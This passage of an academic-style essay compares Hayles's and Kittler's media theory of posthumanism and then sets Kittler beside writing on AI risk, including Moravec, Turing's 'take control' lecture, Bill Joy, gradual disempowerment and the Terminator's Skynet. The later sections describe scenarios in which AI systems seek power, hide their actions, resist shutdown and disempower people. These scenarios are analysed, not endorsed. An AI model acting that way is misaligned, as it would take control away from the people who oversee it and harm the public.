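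Cecchetto notes that Hayles saw the dream of leaving the body as a continuation of liberal humanism, because it only gives the old self-governing mind a new container. This objection is much weaker against Kittler. He thought machines could take over hearing, memory and calculation one at a time, and he never claimed that anyone would survive the transfer. On this point, Kittler is further from Moravec than Hayles's criticism of disembodied information might suggest.

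### Hardware and bodies

Hayles and Kittler both reject the autonomous subject and deny that information can exist without matter. At first glance, they differ in that Kittler draws attention back to the machine's hardware and Hayles to the human body. He traced the workings of a word processor down to voltages, while she examined the bodies that the history of computing had left out.

But each also wrote about the other's main subject. Hayles's studies of electronic literature describe how a digital text depends on layers running from voltages to the words on the screen, and how no one can read it until a machine executes its code. In the 2014 interview she praised a rival theorist for explaining the material basis of a camera sensor. Kittler's account of how children learned to read discusses bodies throughout.

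Hayles and Kittler differ more clearly on what the body contributes. For Kittler, training produces a child's inner self. Hayles thinks the body helps determine what thinking is, and that people then alter the machines that train them. Her example is attention. She distinguishes deep attention, in which a person stays with one difficult object, from hyper attention, in which a person scans many sources quickly and soon gets bored. Phones and networks reward hyper attention, young brains adapt to it, and people who have adapted want devices that reward it even more. She calls this mutual development of people and tools technogenesis.

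The mechanism is plausible, but in the interview Hayles gives no measurements of how far attention has shifted or how much of the shift comes from phones. Kittler's claims about the primers have the same weakness.

The two scholars also come from different traditions. In *Posthumanism's German Genealogies*, Herbrechter quotes the German media theorist Bernhard Siegert, who thought that American posthumanism grew out of the blurred boundary between people and machines. French and German writers instead attacked the idea that human beings are the source of meaning. Kittler brought this position, known as antihumanism, into literary studies in 1980 with an edited volume whose title means "expelling the spirit from the humanities". The title is a pun on the German word for the humanities, which literally means "sciences of the spirit".

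Hayles did not want such an expulsion. When Pötzsch asked whether the humanities might become obsolete, she laughed and said that questions of meaning were still important. She thought computers could search collections too large for anyone to read, and that close reading would continue alongside these searches.

In Siegert's view, German theorists asked how the human had always been mixed with the non-human, rather than how people became posthuman, a phrasing that seems aimed at Hayles's title. This contrast no longer separates them from Hayles, who by 2014 agreed that people had developed together with their tools from the beginning. Siegert's description also fits Kittler badly, since Kittler insisted on a sharp break around 1880.

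Cecchetto objects that Hayles's ethics remain humanist and that she hides this by calling them posthumanist. The objection has some merit, since Hayles called the supremacy of human agency an illusion and described action as spread across people and things, yet asked teachers to encourage deep attention in their students. But a person can make choices without being fully autonomous, and concern for people doesn't depend on the liberal theory of what they are. The objection would be serious if Hayles had to say who is responsible when a system of people and machines does harm, because a theory of distributed agency has the least to offer on that question.

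### What Hayles says about Kittler

Hayles addressed Kittler directly in *Electronic Literature* (2008), her study of works written for the computer. She asked, "should the body be subject to the machine, or the machine to the body?" Kittler represents the first answer, in which media form and discipline bodies. The American theorist Mark Hansen represents the second, because he starts from how a living body feels and makes sense of digital media.

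Boluk, in *Anthological and Archaeological Approaches to Digital Media*, explains that Hayles treated the two positions as the limits of one system, which she called a dynamic heterarchy. Its levels continuously affect one another through feedback. One of Hayles's models for it is a mother and her unborn child.

Hayles offered intermediation, her term for the interaction between human and machine processes, as an alternative to Kittler's determinism. Portela's *Literature as Human-Machine Intermediation* quotes the example of an author writing a program. The author writes a section and runs it. The computer builds its response from binary operations, while the author builds an interpretation from what they see and hear. The author then changes the code, and over many rounds also changes how they think about the work. Hayles also applied intermediation to global finance, where networks let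 traders communicate constantly but the trading culture still draws on older ideas about gender. That case counts against Kittler's habit of explaining media by war.

Boluk complains that Hayles's heterarchy becomes an all-purpose model and replaces conflict with cooperation. The criticism is fair, because Hayles began by calling the relation of body and machine a struggle for dominance, and describing a loop in which each shapes the other doesn't show which has more power. Portela adds that Hayles chose experimental works that comment on their own workings, and that her readings sometimes come close to allegories of her theory.

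The programming example shows that people and computers can form one system, but it doesn't apply to a program that has been running unattended for ten years, which was the kind of case Kittler needed.

### A defence of Kittler

Other readers have welcomed what Hayles wanted to correct in Kittler. Herbrechter quotes the sociologist Nicholas Gane, who in 2005 found in Kittler a "radical post-humanism" in which "human subjectivity is disappearing into the machinery of communication". On this reading, putting people back at one end of the loop would defeat the purpose, because Kittler wanted to study what machines do before asking what anyone makes of it. The obituary *Friedrich Adolf Kittler, 1943–2011* makes the stronger claim that he saw technology as the effacement of the human.

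Kittler could also ask how Hayles knows about the body she wants to restore. Her descriptions of synapses and hormones come from laboratories, which depend on devices that record and measure. The objection is a reasonable warning against assuming that people can know the body without media. But the body isn't a product of those devices, since glands released hormones long before anyone could detect them.

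A better defence uses the idea of cultural techniques, which German scholars took up shortly before 2000. A cultural technique, such as reading or drawing a map, is a chain of operations that links people and objects. Siegert argued that there is no "man" apart from the techniques that produce him. Stephani's reading lesson links a mother, a child, a primer and a set of sounds in this way, and none of them could have produced a silent reader alone. Seen this way, Kittler's history of 1800 already contains the kind of loop that Hayles accused him of missing. His disagreement with her begins with the computer, because he thought its chain of operations no longer needed people.

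### Cognition without consciousness

Hayles's later work bears on that claim more directly. In *Unthought* (2017) she defined cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Cognition in this sense requires some kind of choice. Bacteria, plants and some computers are cognitive, but a glacier isn't, because it can't choose a shady valley over a sunny one. In a 2025 interview with Right Click Save, *When We Became Posthuman*, she summed up the main point of *Unthought* as "you do not need to be conscious to be cognitive". She estimated that conscious organisms make up only five or ten percent of the planet's biomass.

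When a computer holds a train without anyone reading the message, Kittler would say that the system works without meaning. Hayles could say that the machine interprets the number, since the number stands for a blocked line in that setting. They would agree about every physical step and that no person intervenes, but disagree about whether choosing between two addresses in memory counts as interpretation. Hayles's definition needs a clearer account of choice, because a thermostat also selects between two actions according to its surroundings.

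If Hayles is right, a machine that runs without human understanding may still have a limited understanding of its own. That would undermine Kittler's suggestion that meaning disappears along with people, but it would not show that machines need people. Her definition of cognition includes bacteria, which existed for billions of years before humans, so it allows for cognition in a world without humans. In 2014 she already accepted that automated actors in banking make decisions affecting millions of lives. The best reasons for thinking that computers still depend on people remain that people maintain them and give them purposes.

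*Bacteria to AI* (2025) extends Hayles's comparison of different kinds of cognition to artificial intelligence. She had said in 2021 that AI has a body radically different from a human one, though people often talk as if it had none. This brings her close to Kittler's insistence on hardware. The difference in bodies is also a reason to expect that people and AI systems will misunderstand each other and that neither will be a copy of the other. But a machine can replace people at a task without resembling them, as tractors replaced horses.

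Discussing state surveillance in 2014, Hayles called for strong political and legal institutions to prevent governments and companies from abusing digital technology. Her proposal assumes that people can still decide how machines are used, whereas in Kittler's theory they have little power to do so.

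## Human obsolescence in transhumanism and in arguments about AI risk

Hayles expected people to go on deciding how to use their machines. A number of engineers and AI researchers have doubted this, for reasons unrelated to media theory. Some welcome the prospect of people losing that control and others want to prevent it, but nearly all of them are writing about living people, whereas Kittler was mostly writing about the concept of "Man". Some readers have still taken him to predict the end of humanity, so it helps to compare him with writers who did predict it.

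### Moravec's robot children

Transhumanists think people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Moravec, whose uploading scenario Hayles rejected, went further than most. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to match human beings within forty years, by 2028. In passages collected on the quotation site organism.earth, he calmly predicted that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and replaced by its "artificial progeny." He called this future "postbiological" and insisted that it was not oblivion.

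Moravec argued from evolution that culture passes on information, as genes do, and that inventions since the printing press had greatly sped up the flow. Kittler could have accepted that much, since he also treated the press and the computer as part of one history. But Moravec also thought that people were poorly suited to modern life. In a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that evolution had fitted people for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends. They now live among millions of strangers and do work that they have to be trained for, "like animals who have been forced to learn circus tricks". He thought people could change themselves or build children better suited to the new conditions.

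In the talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec gave a timetable based on an admittedly loose parallel with animal evolution. He compared the flexibility of industrial machinery without computers to that of a single-celled organism, and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. A thousandfold increase in computer power during the 1990s would produce something like a reptile, and robots that learned like mammals would follow over the next half century.

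The parallel with animals has been a poor guide to the order in which abilities arrive, though the forty-year estimate looks much more accurate. Computers learned to write essays and prove theorems while robots still lagged behind mammals at getting around a cluttered room. Moravec partly anticipated this, because he also observed that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

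Moravec was cheerful about machines replacing people because he thought of them as humanity's "children". Parents can accept that their children will outlive them because something of theirs carries on, and he thought the same would be true of machines. Kittler's machines are not descendants in this sense. A phonograph takes over the storing of voices, but it isn't anyone's child. Evolution may explain which beings survive, but not whether it would be good for them to replace the ones alive now, so it can't settle whether Moravec was right to be pleased.

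### Turing's "take control"

Turing gave an earlier and more ambiguous version in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He asked his listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible. Such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon surpass people. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a broadcast the same year, he said people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but thought they would feel humbled even so. He thought machines would probably surpass people within a thousand years, if they ever did.

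Turing was at least partly teasing. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and he reassured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Some historians treat these remarks as a joke, and others as satire on people who thought their own work could never become mechanical. On either reading, people in Turing's story lose control but still have work as interpreters, which is nearly the opposite of Kittler's story, where interpretation is the first thing the machines no longer need.

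In *There Is No Software*, Kittler wrote that with the integrated circuit of the 1970s, the programmability of matter could finally "take control," as Turing had predicted. He borrowed the phrase from Turing and cited Turing's Manchester lecture in a note.

"Programmability of matter" has a fairly exact meaning here: a programmer can make standard switches behave like another machine. Shannon had shown in 1937 that simple telegraph relays, wired together in different ways, can carry out any operation of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. On a chip, silicon serves as a resistor that a voltage can control, and its oxide is an almost perfect insulator, so millions of switches can sit side by side at nearly the same temperature without disturbing one another electrically. Kittler illustrated this programmability with an example from Michael Conrad. A combination lock, like a computer,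 has a finite number of states, but its owner can only change the setting. Nobody can rearrange its parts to make it behave like some other device. A computer can imitate the lock, because a programmer can build the lock's behaviour out of standard switches.

This is good engineering, but it isn't what Turing predicted. Turing meant machines that think better than people do. Kittler's chip doesn't have to think, and matter is programmable as soon as someone can arrange the switches. Turing spoke of a remote possibility, and Kittler of something that had already happened. (He also dated it a little late. Engineers had integrated circuits by about 1960, and the novelty of the 1970s was the microprocessor, which put a whole processor on one chip.)

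Kittler's largest change to Turing's phrase is in the meaning of "control." In Turing's lecture the machines take control from people, whereas Kittler never says who lost it. Engineers say that a small voltage controls a larger current, and in that sense chips do control many things, but a programmable circuit does nothing in particular until it has a program. The borrowed phrase makes a fact about circuits sound like a transfer of power. One advantage of Kittler's version over Turing's is that it draws attention to what had changed before any machine could be called intelligent.

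### Loss of control and the *Terminator*

Other writers took the idea of losing control as a warning. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He said his unease began with a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

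Joy also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, about people drifting into such dependence on machines that they can no longer refuse the machines' decisions. This could happen without the machines rebelling, and it is closer to Kittler's ideas than anything else in the article.

Most later writing on AI risk has concentrated on a different danger. AI systems might develop interests that conflict with humanity's without their makers noticing, then seek power, hide what they were doing, and use their better planning to disempower or kill people. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* summarizes this danger before turning to its main subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a blunt version of it in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

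A machine of this kind needs a goal that people get in the way of and the ability to plan, but it doesn't have to hate anyone. Kittler's closed circuit needs neither such a goal nor the ability to plan. The computer that holds a train because the line is blocked has no interest in trains, and it would work the same way if nobody ever travelled on them.

The *Terminator* films, which *Alle Apparate abschalten* cites as the fearful version of stories about runaway AI, are a poor comparison for Kittler because people are still very important in them. An American defence network called Skynet becomes aware of itself, treats people as a threat when they try to shut it down, and starts a nuclear war. Skynet considers people worth killing, and the plot is about whether they can win. Kittler's machines are not hostile to people and would gain nothing by getting rid of them.

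Kittler did much to invite the comparison, though. As Clarke points out in the Electronic Book Review, *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* begins with the observation that optical fibre is immune to the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which would travel through copper cables into every connected computer. The book ends with photographs of Hiroshima before and after the bomb. Clarke complains of "all-or-nothing assertions" that turn local cases into global ones, and the cables are a good example. Glass doesn't carry the pulse, but a network that survived a nuclear war would stop fairly soon if nobody was left to run the power stations.

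Kittler's idea of strategic escalation also requires enemies, but these are usually states that fight each other with machines. His idea does not predict a war between people and computers.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any hostile machine. They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People have some direct control, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't work without them.

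A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, and relies on its citizens to serve as soldiers and clerks, has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. That reason gets weaker if AI systems come to do the work and the state is funded by taxes on the companies that own them. Something similar could happen in companies that no longer need workers, and in a culture where machines make most of what people read and watch. Changes in one area would speed up changes in the others, because wealth influences politics and both influence culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become impossible to reverse.

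The danger in this account doesn't require a power-seeking AI, and 80,000 Hours stresses that it would remain even if researchers learned to prevent one. Each step could also look sensible to the people who take it. For example, a ministry might replace its slowest office with a faster program without meaning to harm anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument closely resembles Kittler's. In his discourse network of 1800, mothers, officials and readers had a place because the network depended on their work. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to people when such places disappear. They discuss an earlier scenario called the "production web", in which automated companies supply one another in a closed loop. This is nearly the same as Kittler's closed circuit, but with goods instead of messages. In a footnote, they also treat individuality as a product of culture, which is a large part of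 what Kittler meant by "so-called Man".

The production web also improves on Kittler's weakest claim, that machines could run without human purposes. Automated firms could keep trading with each other and meeting their sales targets long after the trade had stopped benefiting anyone. The firms would presumably still have owners who could ask for their money, but whether they got it would depend on who ran the courts.

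| View | Who or what loses its place | What drives the change | When | Do machines need goals? | Should anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Living people | Cultural evolution and faster computers | From about 2028 | Probably, as minds in their own right | Yes, by building successors |
| Turing | People as the ones in charge | Machines that learn from each other | Within a thousand years, if at all | Yes, in effect | He mentions turning off the power |
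| Joy | Living people | Three new technologies | The 21st century | Not for every danger | Yes, by giving up some research |
| Power-seeking AI, as 80,000 Hours describe it | Living people | AI systems whose interests conflict with ours | Once AI can out-plan people | Yes | Yes, by preventing such systems |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Living people's influence | Institutions that need people less | Gradually, as AI improves | No | Yes, through research and governance |
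| Kittler | A concept, and then operators and interpreters | Media that outdo each other, often in war | By about 1900 for the concept, the 1970s for the chip | No | He proposes nothing |

Of these views, *Gradual Disempowerment* has the argument closest to Kittler's, because both focus on whether a system depends on people. It differs greatly from him on what should be done. Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure and protect the influence people still have. Kittler offers no such programme, and it is hard to see how he could, because he leaves people out of his explanation.

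### Where are the people who object?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that gradual scenarios also leave people out. The scenarios contain plenty of positive feedback, in which one loss of influence leads to another, but no negative feedback, such as people organizing against the slide towards disaster. Jedlička makes the same complaint about a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses, and calls both technologically deterministic. Critics have accused Kittler of technological determinism for decades.

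The alternative comes partly from the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to a door that somebody has to open and somebody has to decide to walk through. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, it will fail, even if its accounts were in order. In the same way, the expectation of superhuman AI could cause political upheaval before any such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". Butler had already imagined one in *Erewhon*, the novel Turing cited, in which people have destroyed their machines because a scholar persuaded them that machines would evolve to replace them.

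Jedlička is surely right that opposition is likely and that a forecast without it is incomplete. But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think that opposition would become less effective over time. Strikes succeed because employers need workers, and tax revolts succeed because the state needs money. If AI removed these needs, people could still protest, but they would have less to withhold. The objection is therefore much stronger against the early stages of gradual disempowerment than against the late ones, which gives people a reason to act early.

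Kittler's idea of strategic escalation explains why people might walk through Roland's door even when they would rather not, because a state or company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Jedlička notes that China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes, while the American government sees leadership in AI as a way to stay militarily dominant. Each side can regard its own spending as a response to the other's. But rivals have sometimes agreed to limit weapons, so the pressure to escalate doesn't always prevail.

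### What Kittler's account lacks

Kulveit and colleagues offer a testable mechanism. If they are right, governments that depend less on their citizens' work should, other things being equal, treat those citizens worse. Oil states provide a rough test. Political scientists have argued for years about how much oil revenue weakens democracy, but it is clear what kind of evidence would count. Kittler's claim that media outdo each other gives little indication of how fast this should happen, where it should stop, or what would show that he was wrong.

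Kittler also says little about whether any of this is bad for people. This is partly defensible, since a historian of the telegraph doesn't have to cover the welfare of telegraph clerks. Kittler would probably have added that phrases like "human interests" let scholars avoid talking about machines. The question is also hard to answer, because if media shape what people want, a population might lose its influence and still be perfectly content with its AI companions.

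This is a problem for anyone who measures welfare only by asking people whether they are satisfied, but it doesn't make welfare meaningless. Hunger, eviction and imprisonment are bad even for people who have never heard of the autonomous subject, and a government can count the citizens who suffer them. So Kittler's doubts about "Man" give him no good reason to ignore what happens to people, and writers on AI risk clearly handle this point better than he does.

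### What the machines do and what people still supply

AI has changed the evidence for the four claims in Kittler's essays, that machines can run without human handling, understanding, upkeep or purposes. Programmers now often ask an AI system for code, run some tests, and use the result without reading every line. This reduces human handling, but it matters more for understanding, because there may be nobody who knows how the code works, as WordPerfect's programmers knew how their program worked. Someone could still read the code, though, and the fact that nobody has read it doesn't mean that nobody could understand it.

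Engineers know how they trained an AI model and what arithmetic it performs, but they usually can't say why that arithmetic led to one answer and not another. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps explain the answer but isn't a complete record of how they reached it.

Mathematics comes closest to what Kittler had in mind. A proof-checking program confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by the rules, using only the form of the symbols, as in the remark by Kleene that Kittler quoted. If an AI finds the proof and a program checks it, people can know that a theorem is true before anybody understands why. This strongly supports the claim about understanding. It gives less support to the claim about purposes, because mathematicians still choose which theorems they care about and usually want an explanation as well as a guarantee.

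The claim about upkeep looks much weaker. People build and staff the chip factories, run the power stations and repair the data centres, even where machines help with much of the work, and people pay for all of it. Jedlička describes AI research in 2026 as the business of a handful of very large companies, backed by banks, venture capitalists, research organizations and government agencies. If the investors stopped paying, the machines would stop too, however little anyone understood them.

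The same investors and agencies give today's AI goals such as profit and military advantage, so it does serve human purposes, but only those of rather few people. A small group of owners and officials could keep giving orders while everyone else lost the influence that came from being needed. Kittler's machines without human purposes would still not exist, but that would not help most people.
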